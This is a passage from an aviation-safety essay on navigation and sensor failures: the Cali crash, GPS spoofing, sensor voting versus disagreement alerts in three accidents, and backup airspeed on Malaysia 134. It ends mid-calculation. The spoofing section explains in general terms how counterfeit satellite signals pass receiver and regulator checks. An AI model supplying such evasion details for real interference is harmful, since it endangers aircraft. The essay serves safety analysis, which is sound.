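| Point 16 miles from the Cali beacon | D-16 | FF19 |

Typing R brought up 12 beacons from several countries, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them. The first entry was Romeo, about 150 nautical miles from Rozo by the coordinates in the database. Choosing the top entry is usually sensible, because a pilot is more likely to want a nearby beacon than a distant one, and nothing in the list indicated that the right beacon was missing.

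When the pilot confirmed the choice, the autopilot turned the aircraft about 90° to the left, towards Bogotá and the mountains. The aircraft flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending.

To catch this kind of mistake, American Airlines required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. The voice recorder picked up no sign of either. When investigators typed R in a simulator, the map showed a dashed white line pointing off the screen to the east-northeast before they executed the change, so the pilots could have caught the error by looking at the map.

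The pilots soon realised that something was wrong. "Where are we?" the first officer asked. They turned right, but the aircraft was now well east of the valley, and the direct way back to the runway's extended centreline crossed a ridge. They kept trying to find Tulua in the computer, apparently without realising that it was behind them, and neither suggested stopping the descent.

At 21:40 the captain told the controller that they were 38 miles north of Cali and asked whether he wanted them to go to Tulua. Tulua is 43 miles from the Cali beacon, so an aircraft on the proper course would already have passed it. The controller said later that the request made no sense to him, and that he would have told the pilots so if they had spoken Spanish. His English was not good enough to explain this, so he repeated the clearance and asked for their distance, which they gave as 37 miles.

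The figure of 37 miles from Cali did not reveal the problem, because an aircraft at that distance could be in the valley or over the mountains to the east. The distance display on Air New Zealand 901 had the same weakness. The controller knew only what the crew told him, yet Aeronautica Civil believes that both pilots assumed he could keep them clear of high ground. The pilots were used to American airspace, where controllers generally have radar and software that alerts them when an aircraft descends towards terrain.

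### Thirteen seconds of warning

The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15. It was correct, and unlike the map display, it did not depend on the choice of waypoint. But it relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep ridge ahead. According to the FAA's *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA*, the crew had only 13 seconds' warning.

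The pilots applied full power almost at once and raised the nose until the stall warning sounded. Neither noticed that the speedbrakes were still out. An initial study found that if the crew had retracted them one second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point where it first hit the trees, and still climbing. It might have cleared the ridge, though investigators could not be sure. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

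### Who was responsible at Cali

All four of the probable causes Aeronautica Civil listed concern the pilots: they planned poorly and used the automation poorly, failed to abandon the approach, lost awareness of the terrain, and failed to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. It listed the disappearing waypoints and the mismatched names only as contributing factors, alongside the crew's hurry and the speedbrakes.

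In 2000 a US federal jury gave the data more weight, assigning 75% of the fault to American Airlines, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell, which made the flight management computer. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Jeppesen had followed the standard, but it sold pilots a chart and a database that used one letter for different places, and the crew did not know about the difference. But the pilots had several ways to notice the mistake, and a 90° turn is hard to miss for anyone watching the heading.

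### Agreement on paper, agreement by name

At Mount Erebus, the crew checked the route against that morning's flight plan, which came from the computer file that had changed. A second pilot's check would not have helped if both pilots were reading from that plan. Comparing the route with the older coordinates or a map could have shown the change, and the airline could have made this far easier by giving the crew a map with the new route drawn on it.

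The crew at Cali had a paper chart that showed the right beacon in the right place. But a pilot who compared only the names would have seen an R on both the chart and the screen and concluded that they matched. Names could also hide a real match, since D-21 and CF19 were the same point. The pilots needed to compare positions, which takes longer, and they had accepted an approach that left them almost no time. Aeronautica Civil recommended making the displays match the charts as closely as possible, and telling pilots about every difference until then.

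Both aircraft could measure their own positions well enough, and only the crews' ideas about the route were wrong. Since Cali, airliners have carried warning systems that, according to the FAA, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and check the path ahead. A wrong waypoint does not affect that comparison, so such a system would probably have warned both crews much earlier. However, a false satellite position can make the comparison wrong.

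## False satellite signals: one input behind position, clock, terrain warning and radar picture

The terrain warning systems that airliners have carried since Cali normally get the aircraft's position from satellites, which also supply the time and many other values in a modern cockpit. False satellite signals corrupt the aircraft's own position but leave the waypoints correct, unlike the errors at Mount Erebus and Cali.

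Airline crews began reporting false satellite signals in large numbers in September 2023. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, attributes almost all of these signals to military units near conflict zones. The units mostly use them against drones, and the report found no sign that anyone was targeting airliners.

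### Losing a signal and receiving a false one

GPS is the American satellite navigation system, and GNSS is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts. A receiver times the signal from each satellite to work out how far away the satellite is. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*

where *x* is the aircraft's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error in the receiver's clock. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so four satellites are enough to find both the position and the exact time.

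Jamming blocks satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver stops giving a position, and the crew usually notice at once. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, which is easy because the real ones come from 50-watt transmitters 20,000 km away and are weak when they arrive. A spoofer often jams first, which forces the receiver to search for satellites again without a recent position to show that a sudden jump of 60 to 200 nautical miles is impossible.

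A receiver that tracks more than four satellites can detect a single faulty one by leaving out each in turn and checking whether the remaining distances fit together better. But a spoofer can choose a false position *x*′ and broadcast signals that make all the distances fit it, so the check finds no outlier. The A330's voting among three probes fails in the same way when they ice over together.

Spoofing is therefore worse for a cross-check than jamming, because it gives pilots a believable false value, whereas jamming removes a value they might compare and they know it has gone. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European regulator's current bulletin, rates spoofing as the greater risk and notes that no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

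### How one position spreads

OPSGROUP counts at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use GPS. These are some of them:

| System | What it takes from the satellites | What a false signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Position | Shift the map and turn the aircraft off its route |
| Hybrid inertial unit | Corrections to its own position | Pull that position towards the false one |
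| Aircraft clock | Date and time | Change the time, so that text messages to and from controllers fail |
| Look-ahead terrain warning | Position and altitude | Cause a false "pull up", or no warning at all |
| ADS-B, an automatic position broadcast | Position | Send the false position to controllers and other aircraft |

A false satellite position can prevent the flight management computer from using ground beacons to detect the error. The computer can calculate a position from the beacons' distances and bearings without any satellite, but it uses only beacons that its database places within range of the aircraft's supposed position. If that position is 150 miles off, the beacons the aircraft is actually receiving appear too far away, and the computer rejects them.

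A self-contained inertial unit doesn't use satellite signals in flight, so its position drifts slowly but a spoofer can't change it. Crews can still corrupt it by aligning the unit to a false GPS position before departure. Hybrid units, which became common from about 2010, use satellite signals to correct the drift. They also keep calculating an uncorrected position, which spoofing doesn't affect.

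A pilot may therefore find that the map, the flight management computer and the hybrid inertial position all agree, although all three come from one signal. A second GPS receiver adds little as a check because its antenna picks up the same transmitter. A controller who sees the aircraft only through ADS-B also adds little, because ADS-B sends back the aircraft's own error, much as Aeroperú 603's transponder did with altitude. Radar measures where an echo or a transponder reply comes from, so a controller with both radar and ADS-B can see the aircraft in one place and its broadcast position in another.

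Pilots can also detect the false signal where the aircraft combines it with a true value. A false ground speed makes the displayed wind absurd, just as a false airspeed did in the BEA's example of an iced probe. A wristwatch will show that the aircraft clock has jumped. These clues exist partly because the spoofers are not trying to fool pilots. A spoofer who wanted to fool them could send the correct time and move the position gradually.

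### From Baghdad to Newark

The first reports came from about 20 aircraft over northern Iraq. Crews saw growing uncertainty in the computed position, apparent failures of the inertial units and wrong times on the clocks. Some could no longer navigate on their own and had to ask controllers for headings to fly. One aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

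A cockpit photograph from an Airbus A320 cruising in the Baghdad region shows GPS data with the wrong position, the wrong altitude and a ground speed of zero, while the flight management computer still had the right position. A crew that looked at the GPS figures could tell they were wrong, because an airliner can't cruise at a ground speed of zero.

United 83, from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, is a harder case. The aircraft met spoofing early in the flight, and its recorded track jumped about for the rest of the journey. An inertial unit working alone would have drifted smoothly, and a healthy GPS receiver would not have jumped at all. OPSGROUP suggests that the receiver had kept false data about the satellites' orbits, which could happen as follows:

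1. The spoofer imitates satellites that are really below the horizon, and the receiver stores false orbits for them, stamped with a time some hours ahead.
2. The aircraft leaves the area. The receiver picks up the real satellites overhead, and its position and time look normal.
3. Later, the satellites that the spoofer imitated rise. The receiver combines their genuine signals with the stored false orbits, which it does not replace because they have not yet expired.

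This explanation fits the track but is unconfirmed. If it is right, a crew cannot treat a period of normal readings as proof that the receiver has recovered. OPSGROUP advises crews to avoid satellite-guided approaches after spoofing until they are certain it has.

Sometimes only the controller notices the problem. Controllers near the eastern Mediterranean regularly saw aircraft leave Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut on the wrong track, some heading for restricted areas, and the crews were often unaware. One control centre logged 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024 and classed 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 cases, controllers had to give the aircraft headings to fly. The radar was a good independent check, but each aircraft that needs steering takes the controller's attention from the others, and several may need it at once.

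Search and rescue services have a second way to locate an emergency beacon if the GPS position it transmits is false. The satellites that receive the distress signal also locate the beacon from the signal's frequency and time of arrival. In several cases in 2024, the beacon sent a spoofed position and this second method found the real one.

### What the figures count

The longest data series comes from the airline association IATA, whose *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. The figures come from data that aircraft recorded, so they don't depend on how diligently pilots file voluntary reports. But they count only lost signals, so they don't include cases where a receiver locks on to a false signal, known as spoofing. IATA is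 still developing a measure for those.

States divide airspace into flight information regions for air traffic services, and EASA counts affected regions instead of flights. Its list of 25 November 2026 includes 43 regions affected during the previous week, six of them marked for spoofing. Over 30 days, 49 regions were affected and ten were marked for spoofing. EASA detects interference by looking for groups of aircraft whose ADS-B broadcasts report poor position quality, and spoofing by looking for jumps between positions that would require an impossible speed. A spoofed receiver can still report high quality, so a false position that moved slowly enough could pass both tests.

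OPSGROUP counted 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. This count is more direct, but it is now old. It too came from ADS-B data and probably missed some flights. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, lists the systems at risk, including the automatic brakes, but gives no rate.

Interference also occurs far from any war. On 9 November 2026, it affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). On 14 May 2026, a King Air crashed fatally on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. According to the training company FlightSafety, the NTSB's preliminary report does not establish whether the jamming contributed.

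### Pull-up warnings at cruising altitude

The look-ahead terrain warning uses a stored map and the aircraft's altitude from satellites, so spoofing can trigger a pull-up warning at cruising height. The warning computer may also keep the false altitude after the receiver has recovered, so that the warning comes hours later, on the approach to a distant airport. Spoofing does not affect the basic terrain warning, which uses the radio altimeter.

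The FAA told pilots in 2024 that they must either ignore such alerts or fly the required escape manoeuvre, and that they cannot mute the sound. Flying the manoeuvre can also be dangerous. The control centre that logged 2,021 reports recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that were not coordinated with controllers. Pulling up hard at cruising altitude can bring an aircraft close to a stall, and alerts about nearby traffic take lower priority during a pull-up warning.

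Ignoring the warnings becomes a habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of crews hears one genuine terrain warning and one false one in every 100,000 flights. Half of all warnings are then genuine. If spoofing raises the false ones to 99, the genuine share falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%

although the system detects mountains as well as it did before. Even at 1%, climbing is usually the right response, because the cost of being wrong is so high. But crews learn from what has happened to them, and OPSGROUP reports that many already treat the warnings with suspicion and react late. The FAA's current guide for pilots also lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the effects of interference, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). Air France 447 showed where a reputation for false alarms can lead.

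OPSGROUP tells crews to obey the basic warnings immediately, since those remain trustworthy. This is sound advice if pilots can tell, in a noisy cockpit, which part of the system produced the warning. OPSGROUP also proposes a pause, perhaps five seconds, to judge a warning before responding. The pause makes sense at 35,000 feet but is much riskier near the ground. The crew at Cali had a total of 13 seconds to respond to their warning.

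EASA's July 2026 bulletin introduces a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", for pilots who are already climbing, and a matching call that controllers use to warn everyone nearby. This approach seems better because it makes obeying a doubtful warning less dangerous.

### What the remedies would separate

EASA mostly advises finding sources that do not depend on the satellite signal. Pilots should check their position against ground beacons and compare satellite time with another clock. Before flying into an affected area, airlines should check that any system replacing a broken one does not rely on satellites. Controllers should offer pilots headings to fly where they have radar or other independent surveillance. They can also give a time check by radio, though EASA warns that ground equipment may get its time from satellites too. None of this is mandatory, because EASA does not consider the problem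 an unsafe condition that would justify a directive.

The equipment differs in how much it would separate:

| Measure | What it would separate | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer | The computed position and the map | Terrain warning, clock and ADS-B still use the false signal |
| Handheld receiver low in the cockpit | Possibly its own position, if the airframe blocks signals from the ground | It relies on the same satellites and can be fooled too |
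| Receivers for more satellite systems and frequencies | Little, once spoofers copy those as well | All of them depend on weak, public signals |
| Antenna that rejects signals from the wrong direction | Real satellites from a transmitter on the ground | Cost, certification and US export controls |
| Signals with a digital signature | Genuine messages from forged ones | Jamming still works |
| Resetting the receiver and terrain computer in flight | Later readings from stored false data | No protection during the spoofing |

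OPSGROUP found that many pilots misunderstand the first measure, deselecting GPS. They believe it switches off the receiver and so protects the terrain warning, but the receiver stays on and the warning remains unprotected. Pilots would get the protection they expect only if a redesign let them disconnect the receiver from every other system.

Better detection would help in the meantime. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a test based on the strength of the signals instead of the position computed from them. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while counterfeits from one transmitter are unnaturally similar. Such a test could work even when the false position is perfectly consistent, and it needs no new antenna. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor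 Boeing has added to record the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. It runs in the aircraft's maintenance system and sends data to Boeing, so it helps engineers more than the crew in flight. For crews, EASA supports tablet maps of recent interference, which give them time to deselect GPS before the false signal arrives.

Ground beacons are the oldest remedy for false satellite signals and may be the hardest to keep. EASA asks states and air traffic services to keep them working, but the industry has spent years removing them because satellites seemed to make them unnecessary. In some areas where spoofing occurs, the nearest beacons are already hundreds of miles apart.

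## Showing pilots a disagreement or a single value: XL Airways 888T, Turkish 1951 and West Air Sweden 294

An aircraft that receives false satellite signals may still have a correct inertial position, but the map shows the pilots only one position. Whenever several sensors measure one quantity, designers can display every reading, a single value that a computer has chosen, or that value with an alert when the sensors differ.

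Suppose three angle-of-attack sensors read 4°, 4° and 12°. The middle value is 4°. That is correct if the third sensor is faulty, but dangerously wrong if the first two have frozen and the third is the only one still working. In that case, none of the three designs leads the pilots straight to the truth:

| Design | What the pilots see | What they would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 4°, 4° and 12° | The third sensor has failed |
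| Voted value | 4° | Nothing is wrong |
| Voted value with an alert | 4° and a disagreement message | A sensor has failed and the computer has dealt with it |

Showing every reading doesn't help much if the pilots then take a majority vote themselves. It helps if they watch how the readings change. In level flight the wing has to carry the aircraft's weight, and its lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack times the square of the speed. For the same weight and flap setting,

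*α*₂ = *α*₁(*V*₁/*V*₂)²

where *α* is the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which the wing gives no lift, and *V* is the speed. An aircraft that needs 4° at 250 knots needs about 12° at 144 knots. Two sensors that stay at 4° while the aircraft slows down that much must be wrong, however well they agree.

Voting among three sensors works well when their faults are unrelated. Suppose each sensor fails on 1 flight in 1,000. Two of the three would then fail together on about 3 flights in a million. But if careless washing lets water into several sensors on 1 flight in 10,000, that adds 100 such flights per million, and the frozen sensors may well agree.

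### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors outvote a working one

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a check flight before XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The BEA's *Information Sheet I* lists two pilots and five passengers on board.

*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that water entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors while workers were preparing the aircraft for repainting, then froze during the flight. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the two sensors stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. Because the two agreed, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The A330's computers treat airspeed in much the same way.

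The A320 has a protection that normally keeps the angle of attack below the stall, whatever the pilot does with the stick. It could not work with two sensors frozen, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew did not know about the blockage. Back near Perpignan, at about 4,000 feet, they slowed the aircraft to show the protection taking over. It did not activate, and they kept slowing until the aircraft stalled. It crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

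*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper on the BEA's investigation, describes the crew as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. A pilot checking a system knows at what speed it should act and stops if it hasn't acted by then. The crew had a document with the theoretical minimum speeds, but nobody called them out. Comparing the airspeed with those minimums would have been a good independent check, because airspeed comes from the pitot probes, not the angle-of-attack sensors. The pilots could have done this without suspecting that anything had frozen.

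A disagreement alert might have helped too, even if it had identified the wrong sensor as faulty. If the crew had known that the computers had just discarded one of three angle-of-attack readings, they would have had a good reason not to test a protection that depended on the other two.

### Turkish 1951: a fault the crew had noticed

Three months later, on 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots.

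The Boeing 737 flying as Turkish 1951 had two radio altimeters, one for each pilot's display, with no voting between them. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the automatic throttle used the left altimeter. It switched to the right one only if the left system detected its own failure. The left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid, while the right one gave the correct height.

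The first officer, who was new to the 737, was flying with the right-hand autopilot while the captain instructed him and a third pilot observed. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to land. The crew selected a steeper descent to reach it.

The automatic throttle should then have held the selected speed. But it has a landing mode that closes the throttles when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5°, speed control is active and the aircraft is neither levelling off at a selected altitude nor holding one. The radio height read −8 feet, so all the conditions were met and the engines went to idle. The autopilot, which was using the correct altimeter, kept following the glide path. As the speed fell, it could do this only by raising the nose.

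The crew had a surprising number of clues:

| What the crew could see or hear | Cause | What they could have inferred |
|---|---|---|
| −8 feet on the captain's display at times, the correct height on the first officer's | Faulty left altimeter | The fault itself |
| Landing gear warnings, the first above 8,000 feet | False height | Little, because the manuals did not mention the link |
| The left autopilot would not engage | False height stored in its computer | Perhaps a fault on the left side |
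| The captain's flight director bars disappeared | False height | Little, for the same reason |
| "RETARD" on both displays | Throttle in landing mode | Little, because the same word appears in an ordinary idle descent |
| Amber speed brake light alongside the green one | Difference between the two heights | That the fault was still there |
| Airspeed below the selected 144 knots | Throttle no longer holding speed | That they needed more thrust |

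The crew of Turkish 1951 noticed the fault. The captain said "radio altimeter" after one of the landing gear warnings. Soon after the throttles closed, the third pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure and the captain confirmed it. But they apparently did not know that the automatic throttle depended on the faulty altimeter, which neither the manuals nor the training covered.

Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, argues that the crew could reasonably believe they had isolated the problem, because they were using the right-hand autopilot and flight control computer, which had their own radio altimeter. A training exam he reviewed supports this. It taught pilots not to use the right-hand autopilot if the right-hand radio altimeter was out of action, so a pilot might well assume that a fault on the left affected only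 that side.

The pilots did not need to know about the fault to notice the last clue in the table. By the Dutch Safety Board's timings, the speed fell from 144 knots to 107 knots, where the stick shaker started, in 24 seconds, or about 1.5 knots a second. The box around the speed began to flash at 126 knots, which at a steady rate was about 12 seconds before the stick shaker. The pilots were still going through the landing checklist. The airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or break off the approach.

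Dekker defends the crew by arguing that for the first 70 of the 100 seconds that the speed was falling, the aircraft did exactly what they wanted, because they needed to descend and slow down at the same time. After that, he argues, they had to notice that the slowing had not stopped and the mode had not changed, and people are poor at noticing that something has failed to happen. This defence is persuasive for the first 70 seconds but less so for the last part of the approach, when a correct airspeed was flashing in front of them.

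The pilots did not know the throttle's mode, which also hurt the recovery. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward when the stick shaker started, but the captain took over and the automatic throttle, still in its landing mode, pulled them back. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the stick shaker began. By then the aircraft had stalled, with only about 350 feet of height left.

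The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* reports that the Dutch Safety Board did not publish Dekker's study for more than ten years, and that the Board's accident report left out or played down the study's key findings. "Played down" seems fair for the most important finding, that the crew had no information about the link between the left altimeter and the throttle. The Board states this, but its summary of the causes emphasises the crew's failure to monitor speed and recover.

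### Why the 737 had no alert

In 2004 a Boeing safety board had already reviewed two cases from the previous year in which a false radio height had put the throttle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem. It thought the fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough indications to step in.

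That year Boeing also told airlines that if a radio altimeter was not working before departure, crews must not use the associated autopilot or automatic throttle for the approach. It did not give pilots a similar rule for faults in flight. When the Dutch Safety Board asked about this after the accident, Boeing replied, among other things, that a checklist has to start from a failure that an alert identifies, and this failure had no alert. Checklists do work this way, but Boeing was treating the missing alert as a reason not to give pilots a procedure.

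Six similar flights give Boeing's confidence some support. Two were by the same aircraft in the two days before the accident, and four came after it. All six crews switched off the automatic throttle and landed safely. But the four later flights were already on the glide path in a stable approach, where idle thrust is plainly wrong, whereas the crew of Turkish 1951 expected idle thrust.

The lack of an alert also kept engineers from learning of the fault. Dekker reports that a pilot on one of the earlier flights did not report it because no warning flag had appeared. Boeing was judging the risk partly by the number of reports it received. Similarly, the missing alert on the 737 MAX later deprived Lion Air's engineers of a clue.

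By 2006 Boeing was fitting new 737s with software that allows the landing mode only if the two radio heights are within 20 feet of each other. On Turkish 1951 the two heights differed by nearly 2,000 feet when the throttles closed. But the software could not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, and tests after the accident showed that it did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

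### West Air Sweden 294: a caution that disappeared

The pilots of West Air Sweden 294 did get an alert, but only briefly. Their CRJ200, a small jet carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø, was cruising at 33,000 feet on the moonless night of 8 January 2016. Each pilot's display showed the plane's attitude using data from a separate inertial unit, and a standby instrument provided a third attitude indicator. If the pitch or roll on the two pilots' displays differed by more than 4°, a yellow caution appeared on both.

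The displays also had a "declutter" function, which removed secondary information when the aircraft appeared to be pitched more than 30° up or 20° down, or banked more than 65°. The display then showed large red arrows pointing the way to recover. The designers had classed the disagreement caution as secondary information, so the function removed it too.

SHK's *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), by the Swedish accident investigation authority, reconstructs what the pilots saw after the captain's inertial unit failed. The flight recorder stored only that unit's attitude, so the first officer's display comes from a simulation:

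| Seconds after the fault began | Captain's display (false) | First officer's display (correct) | Disagreement caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch starts to rise from 1° | About 1° | None |
| 2 | About 15° up | Almost unchanged | Flashing on both |
| 4–5 | 30° up, red arrows pointing down | Still in its normal format | Only on the first officer's |
| 13 | Red arrows still pointing down | 20° down, red arrows pointing up | None |

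The captain, who was flying, followed his display and pushed the nose down. This took the first officer's display past its own limit, and the last caution disappeared. The caution was designed to appear at a difference of 4°, but the difference was now at least 50°. Four seconds later the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed. It hit the ground upside down 80 seconds after the fault began, killing both pilots.

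Two of the three attitude indicators were apparently right throughout, and a glance at the standby instrument could have shown the pilots which display to believe. Neither pilot mentioned it. They had very little time, and the autopilot had disconnected with an alarm that lasted 18 seconds. The dive then lifted them against their belts and probably threw manuals at the ceiling. When the captain's display showed 15° nose-up, the altimeter and airspeed indicator had not moved. That was a sign that the climb was false, but they might not have moved much in the first two seconds of a real pitch-up either.

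SHK also flew the operator's training simulator and found that its cautions stayed on the display in extreme attitudes. Pilots trained on it could have learned to trust a display without a caution. The operator's manuals did not describe the declutter function.

The simulator's programmed fault was also much slower. The false pitch drifted by 8° a minute, and the caution came on at about 5°, so it took another three minutes to reach 30°. On the accident flight, the false pitch rose by about 6° a second, and the caution was displayed to the captain for about three seconds. An exercise with the slower fault lets a crew practise the checklist, but not deciding within seconds which horizon display is correct.

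SHK mainly recommended a system of standard calls, so that pilots immediately tell each other what they see in unexpected situations. The first officer's first instruction, "Come up", came about 11 seconds after the captain's first exclamation, so speaking earlier might have helped. But if the captain had called "nose high", he would have been wrong, and the first officer would have had to contradict him at once. SHK's other remedy, keeping the caution visible in extreme attitudes, is simpler and does not depend on how well a startled crew communicates.

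The aircraft's manufacturer expected fewer than 5.7 undetected failures of these inertial units per million flight hours. That limit is 5,700 times the rate regulators accept for catastrophes, so safety depended on the comparison between displays and on the crew's response to it.

### The case for and against a single value

Voting works best when one source is wrong and the others are right, as on West Air Sweden 294 and Turkish 1951. If the CRJ200's computers had compared both inertial units with a third and shown both pilots the middle value, the captain would not have seen the false pitch-up. With a third radio altimeter, the computers on Turkish 1951 could have rejected the −8 feet reading in the same way. A single value also means both pilots see the same information. SHK thinks the two West Air pilots understood the situation differently because their displays differed.

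Showing pilots the raw disagreement, however, gives them a problem to solve when they have the least attention to spare. The declutter function existed for this reason, and SHK accepts its general purpose. Its designers went wrong in having it also remove a warning about the display itself.

Voting has drawbacks too. On XL Airways 888T, the computers discarded the only correct angle of attack reading. Faults can also accumulate unnoticed if the computers discard a bad reading without alerting anyone and nobody repairs the sensor before another fails.

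Evidence about how well pilots sort out conflicting readings is harder to weigh. Boeing's records for the 737 list 12 cases between 1999 and July 2009 in which false radio heights activated the throttle's landing mode, and the investigation covered only one crash. This apparently high success rate doesn't show that pilots can tell which altimeter is right, because they only had to notice a loss of thrust or speed. Dekker reports no sign that the earlier crews on the accident aircraft had confirmed what was wrong. SHK's simulator session was the investigators' own test of the equipment, so it gives no success rate for pilots. To measure one, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same sudden fault, without warning, on displays that differ only in how they show the disagreement. They would also have to record which source each crew chose and how long it took.

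Dekker cites NASA research on experienced 737 pilots, which describes their handling of faults as "light-driven": a light comes on, and the crew look up its name in a handbook. Pilots used to this may find it harder to recognise a fault that has no light. If so, displaying two different numbers without an alert is a weak way to tell pilots about a fault, and an alert is worth some distraction.

An alert for disagreement between the 737's radio altimeters would probably have caused little distraction. Boeing estimated that in 2008 one of the two altimeters gave a false height without a failure message 456 times in 7.98 million flight hours, or about once every 17,500 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter such a fault about once every 22 years. Brief differences between healthy altimeters could add nuisance alerts, but a short delay before the alert would filter out many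 of them, as it does for other disagreement messages.

The wording of the alert also matters. The Turkish crew already knew that the radio altimeters disagreed, so an alert about the disagreement would have given them no new information. They needed to know that the automatic throttle was using the bad reading and that they should switch it off.

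## Backup speed scales and synthetic airspeed: Malaysia Airlines 134 and after

Neither voting nor a disagreement alert can recover the airspeed when all the pitot probes are wrong at once. The angle of attack provides another way to find it, because a wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight at a lower speed. Airbus had offered a display based on this relationship for 12 years when the crew of Malaysia Airlines 134 had to fly by it.

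### Covered probes at Brisbane

On the night of 18 July 2018, an Airbus A330 with 229 people aboard took off from Brisbane for Kuala Lumpur with covers over all three pitot probes. *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, explains that an engineer had fitted the covers to keep out mud wasps, which can block a probe during a short stop. That engineer then left to work on another aircraft, and a second engineer saw the covers but later forgot about them. The pilots and ground staff skipped or only partly completed the inspections that should have found the covers.

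| Ground speed (knots) | What happened during the take-off |
|---|---|
| 50 | A red flag replaced the speed scale on both pilots' displays |
| 57 | The captain said "speed, speed", but quietly |
| 100 | The captain called out 100 knots, probably from the ground speed display |
| 153 | The aircraft passed the speed beyond which the crew could not safely stop |
| 162 | The first officer, who was flying, began to raise the nose |

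On the ground, the A330 shows the red flag when the measured airspeed is below 30 knots but the ground speed is above 50. The inertial units supply the ground speed, so this cross-check worked even with every probe covered. The pilots then had 27 seconds to stop. But no chime accompanied the flag, and the first officer seems to have noticed it only at the 100-knot call. Neither pilot had trained for a loss of airspeed data during take-off.

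In the air, the displays showed either the flag or an absurdly low speed. One of the pilots switched the first officer's display to the third air data source, but its probe was covered too. The computers had also discarded the angle-of-attack readings because of the same low-speed cut-off that stopped the stall warning on Air France 447.

The first officer climbed at 9–12° nose-up with high thrust and levelled off at about 11,000 feet. The crew worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed and concluded that all three sources were bad. Twelve minutes after starting the take-off, they switched off all three air data computers, which brought up the backup speed scale. They could not undo this in flight, so they first swapped duties, and the first officer went over the step with the captain before touching the switches.

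The scale got the vane readings through the inertial part of each unit, which did not depend on the covered probes. But switching off the air data also disabled the speedbrakes, normal landing gear extension, automatic cabin pressure control and nose-wheel steering.

The crew used two more sources for the approach. The first officer read out pitch and thrust settings from the handbook, and the controller supplied headings, wind and regular ground speeds. Ground speed was a good estimate of airspeed because winds were no more than about 10 knots. The aircraft was above its normal landing weight when the first officer landed it at a ground speed of 152 knots and stopped about 1,600 metres before the end of the runway.

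A backup speed does not stop people from leaving the covers on. The ATSB's *Flight preparation event involving Airbus A350-941, 9V-SHH, Brisbane Airport, Queensland* (2024) describes another airliner that was about to leave the gate at Brisbane in May 2022 when a refueller at the next stand noticed covers on its probes.

### How lift gives speed

In steady, level flight the lift equals the weight, so

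*W* = ½*ρV*²*S·C*ₗ and therefore *V* = √(2*W* / (*ρ·S·C*ₗ))

where *W* is the weight, *ρ* the air density, *V* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C*ₗ the lift coefficient. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. It rises roughly in proportion to the angle of attack until the wing is close to stalling, so a computer that knows the angle and the flap setting can look it up.

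Take an A330 of 200 tonnes, with a wing area of 361.6 m², a lift coefficient of 0.5 and sea-level air density of 1.225 kg/m³. Its weight is 1.962 million newtons, and

*V* = √(2 × 1,962,000 / (1.225 × 361.6 × 0.5)) ≈ 133 m/s ≈ 259 knots

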